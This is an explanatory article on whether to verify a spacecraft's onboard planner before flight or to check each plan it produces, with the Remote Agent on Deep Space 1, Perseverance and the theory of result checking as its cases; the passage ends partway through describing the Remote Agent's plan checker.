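# Verifying the planner or checking each plan in spacecraft autonomy

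## Plans, planners and what can be verified

Spacecraft autonomy means giving software aboard a spacecraft some of the work that operators on Earth would otherwise do. One part of this is onboard planning, in which the software receives goals, such as photographing an asteroid or driving to the next rock, and works out which activities will meet them, in what order and when. In May 1999 the Remote Agent, a NASA experiment aboard the probe Deep Space 1, became the first artificial intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft, according to *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000). Few later missions have carried a planner, though the Perseverance rover on Mars has used one since October 2023.

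A bad plan can drain a rover's battery or run a motor when it is too cold, and no one can reach the rover to repair it. Engineers can try to verify before flight that the planner will produce only correct plans. Or they can leave the planner unverified and have another program check each plan before the spacecraft carries it out.

### Commanding from the ground

Most spacecraft carry no planner. Operators send them a command sequence, a list of commands with a time for each. NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of its introduction to space flight, describes how a flight project compiles one. Subsystem engineers and instrument scientists submit the commands they want, a sequencing team merges them in time order, and the project debates, tests and simulates the result before transmitting it. The spacecraft stores the sequence in memory and executes the commands by its own clock. A sequence may last weeks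 or months during a quiet cruise between planets, but only hours during a close flyby.

This takes many people a lot of time. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes how a science team and an operations team for Mars Express, a European orbiter, negotiate a plan three months ahead, refine it to a single week, and then refine it every two days into commands the spacecraft can execute.

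Software already checks sequences of this kind. Salcedo and Starbird, in *SEQ_GEN*, described a program of that name at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs most of the agency's planetary missions. The user requests an activity, and the program expands it into commands, simulates their effect on a model of the spacecraft, and flags any conflict or broken flight rule. A flight rule is a written operating restriction that every command sequence must respect. SEQ_GEN can test for states that are forbidden, last too long or recur too often. The user edits the sequence and reruns the simulation until satisfied. This ground process differs from onboard planning in that people write the sequence and read the warnings.

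Perseverance shows what changes. Until its planner took over, the rover followed a master sequence, in which every activity had a fixed time. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, set a simplified Martian afternoon in that form beside the same afternoon as their team now writes it for the planner:

| Activity | Master sequence | Constraints for the onboard planner |
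|---|---|---|
| Remote science (instruments observe from a distance) | Start 11:54:30, cleanup 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; expected duration 53 minutes; needs a warm mast and cameras |
| Drive | Start 13:12:34, cleanup 15:10:21 | After remote science; needs warm drive motors; never during a radio pass |
| Post-drive imaging | Start 15:19:50, cleanup 15:53:54 | After the drive; never at the same time as remote science |

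The master sequence allows remote science 71 minutes before cleanup begins, though the team expects it to take 53. If it does, about 25 minutes pass before the drive starts. Operators accepted such gaps because a fixed schedule has to work even when activities run long. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than predicted, on average.

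### What a planner on board adds

The right-hand column of the table leaves out most of the start times, which the planner has to find. A plan is a timed set of activities that should reach given goals from a given starting state, and a planner is software that searches for one. Perseverance's software is closer to a scheduler, which mainly assigns times and resources to activities that people have already chosen, but its developers call it a planner, and the difference seldom matters when deciding whether to trust it.

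To plan the afternoon, the software needs the goals and the starting state (the time, the battery's charge and the temperature of the motors). It also needs a domain model, which describes the spacecraft's activities, their durations, the resources they use and the constraints between them. For example, the model includes how long a cold motor takes to warm up and how much energy the heater draws. Perseverance's operators send up part of this model with each day's activities. Each application needs a new domain model, while the search engine changes little. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, wrote that experience had shown that most errors were in the domain models.

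Suppose the ban on driving during a radio pass is a flight rule. On the ground, a reviewer can check a finished sequence against the written rule. With a planner on board, someone has to translate the rule into a constraint, as in the table, and the rover then follows the rule only if the translation is correct and the planner's plans satisfy the constraint.

Two further pieces of software stand between the plan and the hardware. The executive carries out the plan and reacts when activities run late or fail. On Perseverance, it can start the drive early if remote science ends early and resources allow, or delay the drive if the motors are colder than predicted. Fault protection detects dangerous states and puts the spacecraft in a safe one, regardless of the plan. Most spacecraft have it, with or without a planner, because signals take too long to travel for operators to respond in time,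 as NASA's *Chapter 11* explains. NASA's *Fault Protection* specifies that in a response called safing, the spacecraft terminates its stored sequence, powers off non-essential equipment and, with some exceptions, keeps its radio links open in both directions. Safing causes lost observations and extra work for the flight team. Fault protection also does little to prevent wasted time, because a plan that photographs the wrong rock need not put the rover in any state that looks dangerous.

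This arrangement leaves no room for the review step. Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). Operators simulate the day's plan on the ground before they send it, using software built from the flight code, but Connell and colleagues warn that the schedule on the rover can differ greatly from the one on the ground. As Pecheur described the change, experts commanding a spacecraft choose a response to each situation as it comes up, whereas an autonomous controller already contains, implicitly, a response to every combination of events that might occur. Tests can exercise only a small part of those combinations.

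### Two ways to fail

In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) wrote that, at the highest level, a planner can fail either by producing no plan within its time limit or by producing an incorrect plan.

A plan counts as correct if its commands to the spacecraft are consistent with the accepted requirements. For example, a plan is incorrect if it starts the rover's drive during a radio pass or before the motors are warm.

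A planner converges when it finds a plan within its time limit. It can fail to converge even when a plan exists. The number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so, as Smith and colleagues noted, there will always be solvable problems that the planner cannot solve in time. Engineers cannot easily distinguish these from problems that have no plan, because deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

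The harm from a planner finding no plan, or producing an incorrect one, depends on when it happens. Before the Remote Agent requested a plan, its executive put Deep Space 1 into an idle state in which the spacecraft could stay indefinitely without harm, so a failure to converge meant lost time. An engine burn to enter orbit around a planet cannot be postponed, so a planner that returns nothing at that point could cause the loss of the mission. An incorrect plan might spoil one photograph or destroy the spacecraft.

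### Verification and validation

Correctness in this sense is only as good as the requirements behind it, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Validation checks whether the specification is what the mission needs.

In the rover example, the photographs must come after the drive, but "after" can mean more than one thing. Perseverance's software lets operators require either that an earlier activity has succeeded or only that it has finished, even in failure. Suppose the specification requires only that the drive has finished, and the drive aborts halfway. A planner that then schedules the photographs has met its specification, so verification will find no error. The photographs are useful if the team wants pictures of wherever the rover stopped, but if it wanted pictures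 of the destination, they only fill the rover's memory. Only people who know the purpose of the drive can decide which requirement the specification should contain.

Validation thus depends on human judgement, and the people judging a specification read a translation of it. Smith and colleagues wrote the Remote Agent's requirements in formal logic and had spacecraft engineers review English versions of them. They conceded that the requirements might be incomplete and that the English might not match the logic.

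Flight rules can also include workarounds for the planner itself. Parjan and Gaines report that when testers found an anomaly in Perseverance's planner, the remedy was sometimes a new flight rule for operators instead of a repair to the code. In the planning literature, a "plan validator" is a program that compares a finished plan with a formal specification, which is verification by the definitions above.

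### The two strategies

Let x be a planning problem, made up of a starting state and a set of goals. Let P be the planner and P(x) the plan it returns for x, if any. Let S(x, p) mean that plan p is correct for x according to the specification.

Verifying the planner means showing, before flight, that

for every x on which P returns a plan, S(x, P(x)) is true.

Checking each plan requires a plan checker C, a program that takes a problem and a finished plan and accepts or rejects the plan. Every time the planner returns a plan, the spacecraft or its operators run C on it, and the rule is

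execute P(x) only if C(x, P(x)) = accept.

Verification covers every problem the planner could receive, which for the Remote Agent meant billions of possible inputs, while a check covers only the current problem. Testing the planner on sample problems before flight is a partial substitute for verification. It establishes S(x, P(x)) for the problems in the sample, but whether the planner is correct on other problems has to be inferred. Chien (2022) points out in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence.

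The verification formula does not require convergence, so a program that never returns a plan satisfies it. A mission therefore needs a separate claim that P returns a plan within the time limit for the problems the mission is likely to meet. Nobody can expect this of every solvable problem, so the claim has to be about likelihood or a restricted set of problems. Smith and colleagues set out to show convergence on all of the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

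There is also the matter of how anyone would prove the formula. Smith and colleagues split the work in two. Write M for the domain model and R for the requirements. Then

if P(x) obeys M, and M entails R, then P(x) satisfies R.

Whether the planner's output always obeys the model depends on the search engine. Pecheur thought the engine's designers could settle this once, after which each mission could trust the engine as C programmers trust their compiler. Each new model, however, must be checked to see whether it entails the requirements. According to Chien, a proof typically needs three formal descriptions: the domain model, the planning algorithm and the conditions to prove. Writing down the algorithm and the conditions takes a great deal of effort, mostly for the proof alone, and the finished descriptions may themselves contain errors.

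Checking moves the burden to C. A sound checker never accepts a plan that breaks the specification:

for every x and every p, if C(x, p) = accept, then S(x, p) is true.

Someone has to establish this too, and it must hold for every plan that C might be given, however bad. The hope is that C is much simpler than P, which would shrink the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the safety claim to hold. Theorists of result checking began to formalize that hope in 1989.

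Soundness does not cover what happens after a rejection, and even a checker that rejects everything is sound. When C correctly rejects a plan, the spacecraft has no plan, just as if the planner had failed to converge. It then needs another attempt, a stored fallback or a safe way to wait.

The errors a checker can catch also depend on the source of its specification. If engineers derive the specification from the planner's own domain model, the checker can detect plans that violate the model but not errors in the model itself. For example, if the model gives the rover's motors too short a warm-up time, the planner can schedule too little warm-up and the checker will accept the plan. This is a shared-model error, a mistake in the model that both programs rely on. Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself" and wrote a separate set of requirements for spacecraft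 experts to review. Verifying the planner has the same weakness if the conditions to prove come from the domain model.

Both formulas are about the plan P(x), but what happens on the rover can differ from that plan for two reasons. First, the starting state in x comes from sensors and estimates, so it may be wrong, and a plan that is correct for a battery at 80% charge may be dangerous for one at 60%. Second, the executive moves activities while the plan runs. If the motors warm slowly and the executive delays the drive, the new start time may not appear in any plan that was verified or checked. Keeping the drive clear of the radio pass then depends on the executive as well.

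## The argument for checking results, from 1989

The idea of checking each answer instead of proving the program correct developed outside spaceflight. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in a 1988 project summary, reproduced in the grant database Grantome (1988). They wrote that someone who runs a program on only a few inputs needs proof only that its outputs on those inputs are correct, not that the program is correct on all inputs.

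### Programs that check their work

The Berkeley example was graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of G can turn it into H. If a program reports that G and H are isomorphic and supplies the relabelling, anyone can check the result by applying the relabelling and comparing the lines.

A "no" gives the checker nothing to inspect, so it tests the program further. It picks G or H at random, shuffles the labels, and runs the program again to find out whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program returns yes for every copy of G and no for every copy of H. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G can't be distinguished from a shuffled copy of H, so the program's answers will match the checker's choices only about half the time. A false "no"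 has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds of this test.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) gave a general definition of result checking. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) restates it for a program P that is meant to compute a function f. A checker for f may use random numbers and may run P as a subroutine. It must reject with high probability if P's output on the given input is wrong, and accept with high probability if P is correct on every input. If P is correct on the given input but wrong on some other, the checker may do either.

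To check a "no" answer, the checker runs P on many shuffled graphs. An error on any of them shows that P has a bug, but not whether the original answer was right, so the checker can reject a correct answer. An acceptance is evidence only about the answer being checked. A 1991 project summary in Grantome describes checking as a compromise between verification, which is hard to do, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

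Graphs are exact, but much of a spacecraft's software computes with real numbers and must meet deadlines. Wasserman and Blum (1997), in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, asked how checkers would have to change for such systems. They proposed that a checker generate and process its random numbers in advance, then store them and reuse them across checks. Their case study was on linear transformations, which include the Fourier transform.

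A checker can test whether a program has correctly multiplied a vector x by a fixed n-by-n matrix A to get y. Before the run, it stores a random vector r and the product s = rA. During the run, it compares r·y with s·x. If y = Ax, the two numbers agree apart from rounding, and if y is wrong they will probably differ. Repeating the comparison with several random vectors makes it unlikely that an error goes undetected. Each comparison takes 2n multiplications, so for n = 1,024 it takes 2,048, compared with more than a million to compute Ax directly. Because of rounding, the comparison needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance get through.

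### Answers that come with evidence

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula moved most of the work to whoever supplies the answer. In his example, an operating system receives a program from a stranger. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what foreign code may do, and the stranger must attach a proof that the program obeys it.

The stranger, not the owner, has to find that proof. A simple procedure derives a logical formula from the program text, and if the formula is true, the program keeps to the policy. The stranger proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program. The owner derives the formula independently and checks that the attached proof proves it, since otherwise the stranger could attach a valid proof of something harmless. Tampering with the program or the proof either makes validation fail or produces another safe program.

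After that the program can run without further safety checks. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. His hand-written filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language that operating systems used to keep such code safe. His examples were small, though, and he doubted that his way of producing the proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. He also proved only what the policy covered, so a filter that safely discarded the wrong messages would pass.

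An attached proof of this sort is a certificate, which is extra evidence produced with an answer that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Researchers have also studied how simple that program can be. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code whose trusted part (the logic, the safety policy and the checker) is fewer than 2,700 lines long.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman applied the same reasoning to compilers in *Translation Validation* (1998). A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly takes a lot of work, and each new release requires revisiting the proof. Pnueli and colleagues proposed automatically verifying the translation after every run of the compiler. In 2000, two years after this proposal to check compilers' output, Pecheur likened a proven planning engine to a trusted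 compiler.

McConnell and colleagues collected more than a hundred algorithms that return certificates and argued that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs in their standard form, while McConnell and colleagues insisted that programs return certificates. Blum and Kannan also let a checker be any program that runs in polynomial time and assumed it was correct, an assumption that McConnell and colleagues thought reasonable only for very simple programs.

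They had learned this from a bug. LEDA, a library of algorithms that two of them had worked on, included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the program declared some planar graphs non-planar, and users had no way to notice. The repaired version returns evidence for its answer, which is a layout if the graph is planar and a part of the graph that can't be drawn without crossings if it isn't. The module that searches for the answer has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. The library's module for finding the largest possible set of pairs in a graph has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The first planarity test to return such evidence was much slower on large graphs than the one it replaced, and an equally fast one took some time to develop.

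A plan is already evidence of this kind, because it lists what the spacecraft will do and when. A checker can test it directly, with no extra certificate and no second run of the planner. In 1999, Feather and Smith applied this idea to spaceflight in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, where they justified their checker for the Remote Agent's plans as an instance of Blum's notion of a simple checker.

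### Why an accepted plan is correct

In the central argument, P is any planner, C is a sound checker, and the spacecraft executes the plan P(x) only if C accepts it.

1. Suppose the spacecraft executes plan p for problem x.
2. By the execution rule, C(x, p) = accept.
3. By soundness, for every problem and every plan, acceptance implies correctness, so S(x, p) is true.
4. Since p and x were arbitrary, every plan that the spacecraft executes is correct.

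No line of the argument mentions how P works. The conclusion would still hold if the planner were full of bugs or chose activities at random. A random planner would rarely produce an acceptable plan, but convergence is not part of the claim.

Each line depends on something else being correct. The second holds only if nothing reaches the executive except through the checker and the plan that runs is the one C examined. The checker must also receive the true x. McConnell and colleagues warn that a faulty program can alter its own input, so they have the checker keep a private copy of the input or control every change to it. On a spacecraft, the planner and checker may share a processor and memory. The argument does not cover a planner that overwrites the checker's memory, because it assumes that P only hands over a plan.

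The trusted base then changes as follows.

| Part of the system | If the mission relies on the planner | If a checker examines every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's search engine | Must be right | May be wrong |
| Planner's domain model | Must be right | May be wrong, unless the checker uses it too |
| Specification of a correct plan | Must be right | Must be right |
| Plan checker | Absent | Must be right |
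| Software between planner and executive | Must deliver the plan unaltered | Must also block every unchecked plan |
| Estimate of the starting state | Must be right | Must be right |
| Executive | Must be right | Must be right |
| Compiler, operating system, processor | Must be right | Must be right |

The list loses one large item and gains one small one, but most of it stays the same. How much this helps depends heavily on the second row, because most of the errors Fox and colleagues found were in the domain models.

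The last row is also less of an obstacle for a checker than for a planner. McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly, a proof about any program also needs a proof about the compiler and hardware beneath it. Many popular programming languages also lack the exact definition that a proof requires, but a checker computes so little that it can be written in a slower language that supports proofs.

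### Why checking costs less than planning

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that propositional planning is PSPACE-complete. Propositional planning is the simplest standard form of planning, in which a finite list of true-or-false facts describes the state and each action changes some of them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No known method solves them in polynomial time, and most theorists believe none exists.

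Checking a finished plan requires no search. The checker starts from the initial state, confirms that the first activity's conditions hold, updates the state, and goes on to the next activity. At the end it compares the final state with the goals.

Twelve activities have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orderings, and checking one ordering takes twelve steps. A computer that tried a thousand orderings a second would need five and a half days to try them all. A thirteenth activity multiplies the number of orderings by thirteen but adds only one step to the check. Good planners don't try every ordering, and they usually discard almost all of them early. The theorem implies only that no shortcut will work on every problem, unless most theorists are wrong.

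Activities on a real spacecraft overlap, which makes the check more complicated but not fundamentally different. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) define a timed plan as correct if it meets three requirements whenever an activity starts or ends. The conditions for starting or ending must hold, the conditions that ongoing activities need throughout must hold, and simultaneous changes must not interfere with one another. A plan with twelve activities has at most 24 such moments to check. Abdulaziz and Koller also warn that such rules can make a plan validator so complicated that it is no more trustworthy than the planner, so they proved theirs correct with a theorem prover.

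The exception is when the plan is very long, because checking is fast only relative to the length of the plan, which can be exponential in the size of the problem. For example, a problem might have 40 switches in a row, all off, with one action for each switch. An action can be used only if its switch is off and all the earlier ones are on. It turns its switch on and all the earlier ones off. The switches then behave like the digits of a binary counter, so turning all 40 on takes 2^40 − 1 actions, about 1.1 trillion. A checker that handled a million actions a second would need almost 13 days.

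This case seldom arises in spacecraft scheduling. Operators usually list the activities they want, and the spacecraft performs each one once or a few times, so the plan cannot be much longer than the list.

### A battery check

For example, a rover's battery holds 100 watt-hours (Wh), starts full, and must never fall below 40. A drive uses 35 Wh, an image uses 10, and a relay pass, which sends data through an orbiter, uses 20. A recharge adds 30 Wh, up to the limit of 100. The goals are one drive, one image and one relay pass.

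If the planner returns drive, image, relay, the checker computes the charge after each activity as 65, 55 and 35. It rejects the plan because 35 is below 40. If the planner instead returns drive, recharge, image, relay, the charges are 65, 95, 85 and 65. None is below 40 and the plan includes all the goals, so the checker accepts it.

The checker must also test whether the plan achieves its goals. If it looked only at the battery's charge, it would accept an empty plan, which never drains the battery. McConnell and colleagues describe the same problem in sorting, where a checker must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the items that went in.

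Of the 24 ways to order the four activities, 12 pass. The recharge has to come second or third. If it comes first, the battery is already full and gains nothing, and if it comes last, the charge has already fallen to 35. A planner has to find this constraint, but the checker only applies the same few additions and comparisons to each plan.

Then the wheels slip in loose sand and the drive uses 65 Wh instead of 35. The accepted plan breaks the limit at its first step, because only 100 − 65 = 35 Wh remain. The plan was correct according to the checker's table, which lists 35 Wh for a drive.

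The plan also had a fair margin. It would have worked if the drive had used up to 60 Wh, 71% more than predicted. At 65 Wh, no order of activities works, because even a full battery cannot supply enough energy for the drive. With the correct figure in the model, the planner would have had to report that the goals were impossible, and the operators could have split the drive in two.

### How many defects remain

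Chien quotes several published figures for the defects that remain in software after release, and gives the size of Perseverance's planner as about 56,000 lines of code. These figures allow a rough comparison with a checker, assumed to be 2,000 lines long because no such checker for the planner is on record. The last two columns below are calculated by multiplication.

| Where the rate comes from | Defects per 1,000 lines | Planner, 56,000 lines | Checker, 2,000 lines |
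|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 11 | 0.4 |
| A broad reliability survey | 1.4 | 78 | 2.8 |
| A survey of military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 | 10 to 110 |

At the first three defect rates, the planner would have between 6 and 78 leftover defects and the checker between zero and three. The military survey shows how much these estimates depend on whose software one takes as typical. JPL's testing and reviews are a reason to expect the lower rates, but nobody has measured the planner's actual rate.

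This is a weak estimate, and the comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks. The planner has 28 times as many defects in every row because its 56,000 lines are 28 times the checker's 2,000, so any defect rate would give the same ratio. The estimate assumes that defects are equally dense in both programs, and a checker that has to handle timing, heat and alternative activities could be much longer than 2,000 lines.

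Counting defects also gives them all equal weight, but many planner defects would never produce an incorrect plan. A checker defect does harm only if it makes the checker accept a kind of incorrect plan that the planner actually produces. None of the figures includes errors in the domain model.

### When planner and checker share an error

The failure rates of the planner and the checker can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose they are, and take invented rates in which one plan in 1,000 is incorrect and the checker misses one incorrect plan in 100. The spacecraft would then execute one incorrect plan in 100,000. At Perseverance's rate of 16 schedule revisions a day, that would be one in about 17 years, compared with about six a year without a checker.

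The multiplication doesn't hold for a shared-model error, such as the 35 Wh for a drive, because the checker misses every incorrect plan the error causes. Suppose only a tenth of the incorrect plans come from such errors. The rover then executes an incorrect plan about once in 9,200, nearly eleven times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and almost all of those plans come from the shared tenth. Improving the checker's code would hardly help, because the remaining risk is in the table of costs.

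A second table, prepared by other people, would catch a mistyped or outdated number, but it might not catch the slipping wheels. If both teams took their figure from the same test drives on firm ground, both tables would have the same wrong figure of 35.

Margins help against moderate errors. A checker that assumed every drive used 50 Wh would accept the plan above and reject one that started with 85 Wh. But the margin also makes the checker reject plans that would have worked, and operators who lose enough observations this way will want it reduced.

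Beyond that, only measurement can correct the model. During the bad drive, the rover could detect that it had used 35 Wh without arriving, stop, and plan again from its actual charge. The executive and fault protection do this kind of work, which neither the planner nor the checker can do before the drive begins.

### What happens when there is no accepted plan

A checker cannot produce a plan, and it cannot easily confirm that none exists. It can step through a plan that the planner returns, but the answer "no plan exists" gives it nothing to step through, and nobody knows a short certificate that would work for every impossible problem. McConnell and colleagues explain why a bare yes or no is hard to check. If a fast checker could confirm such answers without further evidence, one could give it both "yes" and "no", see which it accepted, and so solve the original problem fast.

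A failed check is a more serious problem on a spacecraft than in a compiler. According to the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a compiler stops when its translation fails the check, and one must hope that this is rare. A programmer can wait for a repair, but a spacecraft keeps using power while it waits.

For some computations, a faulty program can still be used to get the right answer. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a routine that adds correctly for most pairs of numbers. To find x + y, a program picks a random r and uses the routine to compute (x + r) + (y − r). Because the inputs are randomized, all three additions are likely to avoid the pairs on which the routine fails. Wasserman and Blum also studied this kind of method, called a self-corrector. It relies on the structure of addition, but planning problems have no such general structure, so a planner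 that fails on one set of goals cannot be corrected by having it plan for random goals and converting the result.

The spacecraft can run the planner again with different settings or fewer goals. This adds no risk of an incorrect plan if the checker is sound, but it does if the checker occasionally accepts incorrect plans. If a bug makes the planner produce only incorrect plans, and the checker accepts one in 100 of them, the chance that it accepts at least one in 100 independent attempts is 63%. A mission that allows retries should limit them and treat a long run of rejections as a sign that something is broken.

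A stored plan is another option, but whether it is correct depends on the starting state. In the battery example, taking an image and then making a relay pass is safe if the battery starts at 70 Wh but unsafe if it starts at 69 Wh. The spacecraft therefore has to check the fallback against its current state, and the checker may reject that plan too.

The last fallback must be a behaviour that is safe from every state the spacecraft is likely to be in, such as pointing its solar panels at the Sun and waiting. There is no further check after it, so engineers must verify it before flight by proof or by testing. They can reasonably hope to do this because waiting is far simpler than planning. A burn into orbit cannot wait, so the mission needs a sequence for it that people prepared and checked in advance.

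## The Remote Agent planner and its plan checker, 1997–1999

The Remote Agent planner was the first planner to control a spacecraft. Its developers used a plan checker during testing to decide whether the planner's output was correct, but they flew the planner without the checker.

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including an ion engine and a system that worked out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids. The Remote Agent began as a six-month prototype in 1995, and its developers then spent more than a year building it as part of the probe's main flight software. In March 1997 the project switched to software from an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment lasting at most six days. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, puts the cost of the whole effort at $8 million, including $3 million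 for the experiment after that change.

### How the planner worked

The Remote Agent consisted mainly of the planner, the executive and Livingstone, a diagnosis program that inferred from sensor readings which components were working. Operators supplied a mission profile, a file of goals for the whole experiment, such as an hour of navigation work a day and at most 12 hours of thrust. A small program called the Mission Manager selected the goals for the next period, added the current state of the spacecraft and passed both to the planner.

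The planner laid out its plans on parallel timelines. One timeline showed where the spacecraft was pointing, another whether the camera was on or off, and another the state of the engine. The planner filled each timeline with tokens, which are stretches of time during which something happens or stays the same, such as turning towards an asteroid or pointing steadily at Earth.

For each type of token, the domain model listed the other tokens that had to accompany it. A thrusting token needed 2,416 watts of power. It also needed a token for steady pointing that covered its whole length, and tokens for engine standby immediately before and after.

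Suppose a goal calls for pictures of an asteroid. The planner adds a token for taking them. The model requires the camera to point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner also adds a pointing token. If the spacecraft was pointing elsewhere, the model also requires a turn, and the planner gets the turn's duration from the attitude control software. If the turn overlaps a period of thrust, which needs steady pointing in another direction, the planner has to undo an earlier decision.

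The planner used chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice and tries the alternatives to it before moving back to the previous choice. The method is simple, but it is slow when an early choice causes a conflict, because the search can try many combinations of later choices before it returns to the early one. The developers called this thrashing, and they gave the planner heuristics, rules about which option to try first, to make it less common.

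A finished plan had 50 to 80 tokens, including 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out. Producing one took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor, so the executive requested each plan one to four hours before it was due to start. The executive then ran the plan before anyone on Earth had a chance to look at it. If the executive could not repair a fault, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in its idle state and asked for a new plan that took the fault into account.

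### Choosing the test cases

Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, decided to test variations on the scenarios they expected to fly. They ruled out exercising every path through the program, which testers of traditional flight software try to do.

Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, among them the start time of the plan, the position of the camera's switch, the number of asteroids to photograph and the duration of turns. For each parameter, a test engineer chose only a few values to try, either those that looked like boundaries or a high, a middle and a low one. Even these allow about 30 billion combinations.

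To reduce the number of test cases, they used all-pairs testing. Three settings that can each be 0 or 1 have eight combinations, but the four cases 000, 011, 101 and 110 include every pair of values for any two settings. Those four cases will therefore expose any bug that depends on only one or two settings, but they will miss a bug that appears only at 111. The number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of settings, so a few hundred cases can cover every pair of values in a system with more than eighty settings.

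Each all-pairs case differed from the others in many ways, so when one failed it was hard to tell why. The team therefore also built an "all-values" set, in which each case changed one parameter of a problem that the planner was known to solve. If a case failed, the changed parameter was the cause.

The team tested the planner with 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases that exercised its interfaces. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, and Bernard and colleagues count 269. A round of testing took nearly six work-weeks, and the team ran one for each new software release, every six to eight weeks.

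Running the test cases took half a day of work. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took about three weeks, because the domain model and file formats kept changing, sometimes without notice. Most of the remaining time went to working out why cases had failed. When the planner returned an incorrect plan, the checker identified the offending activities, and diagnosis took two or three days per round. When it returned no plan, an analyst had to read through a record of the search for signs of excessive backtracking, which took eight to ten days.

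The Remote Agent team did nearly all of this testing on ordinary workstations, where the planner could run many cases in a batch. The more accurate copies of the spacecraft's hardware ran in real time, and other teams needed them too. On one of them, the team managed ten tests in four weeks.

### From six days to two

In March 1999, two months before the flight experiment, the Deep Space 1 project changed the scenario. It wanted the camera left on between uses, because switching it off affected temperatures, and no more than 12 hours of thrust, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one.

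The new scenario kept the same types of goals but removed the gaps between activities. In the six-day scenario, the planner could usually fit a new activity into a gap without undoing anything, but in the new one it had to backtrack. Bernard and colleagues report that many new problems were found in the last four months of the project, after formal testing had ended, and that in the vast majority of them the planner was working correctly but could not finish in time. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and in another that it caused new failures to converge. These statements are compatible if a slow search does not count as a bug.

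Another problem was that the tests had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, and some real turns could take more than an hour.

The team had no time to repeat the whole campaign for the new scenario, so it concentrated on the plan's start time, which a fault could make unpredictable. A request for a new plan could come at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. From their knowledge of the model, the developers worked out 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and tested 88 start times at, near or between them. These tests uncovered two more bugs. They also let the developers estimate that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes of the two days, and the team prepared a procedure for that case.

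Unlike the earlier cases, these 88 came from an analysis of the model. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Testers of ordinary code can count the lines their tests have executed, but nobody had an equivalent for a planner's domain model, so the team could not say which parts of the model its cases had missed. One bug, for example, appeared only for certain combinations of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next round of asteroid pictures, and the duration of the turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing doesn't reliably find bugs of this kind, and the developers found this one by luck. An equation relating the three quantities would have shown them where to test.

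Late in the project, the team became reluctant to fix the bugs it found, because any change to the planner put earlier test results in doubt and there was no time to repeat the tests. From January 1999, a board of senior members voted on every proposed change. It received 66 requests and refused 18, including six of the last ten. When it refused a fix, the team tried to avoid the bug by restricting the scenario.

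### The plan checker, step by step

Each round produced hundreds of plans, too many to check by hand. The checker grew out of trials by Martin Feather, a verification specialist at JPL. In early 1997 he had loaded design documents into a database and queried it for inconsistencies. Feather and Smith describe how he adapted the idea to plans, first in a pilot study and then in a tool that the planner's developers could run without him.

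The checker worked as follows.

1. Feather defined a database structure that could hold a plan's activities. He did this once, by hand.
2. For each new plan, a program loaded the activities and their start and end times into the database.
3. Another program translated the planner's constraints into database queries. There were over 200 of them, counting each clause separately.
4. The database evaluated every query against the plan, and the checker reported which constraints the plan satisfied, which it broke, and which activities were involved.

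One of the simpler constraints concerned the schedule for the ion engine, which alternates between thrust segments and idle segments with no gaps. Without its notation, the constraint reads:

```
Idle_Segment
   lasts at least 1 time unit
   meets a Thrust_Segment
   is met by a Thrust_Segment
```

"Meets" has an exact sense here. One activity meets another if the first ends at the very moment the second starts. The translator split the constraint into its clauses, so that an error report would be as specific as possible. The first became, in effect:

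```
for every x in the plan:
   if x is an Idle_Segment,
   then there is a y in the plan such that
      y is a Thrust_Segment and x meets y
```

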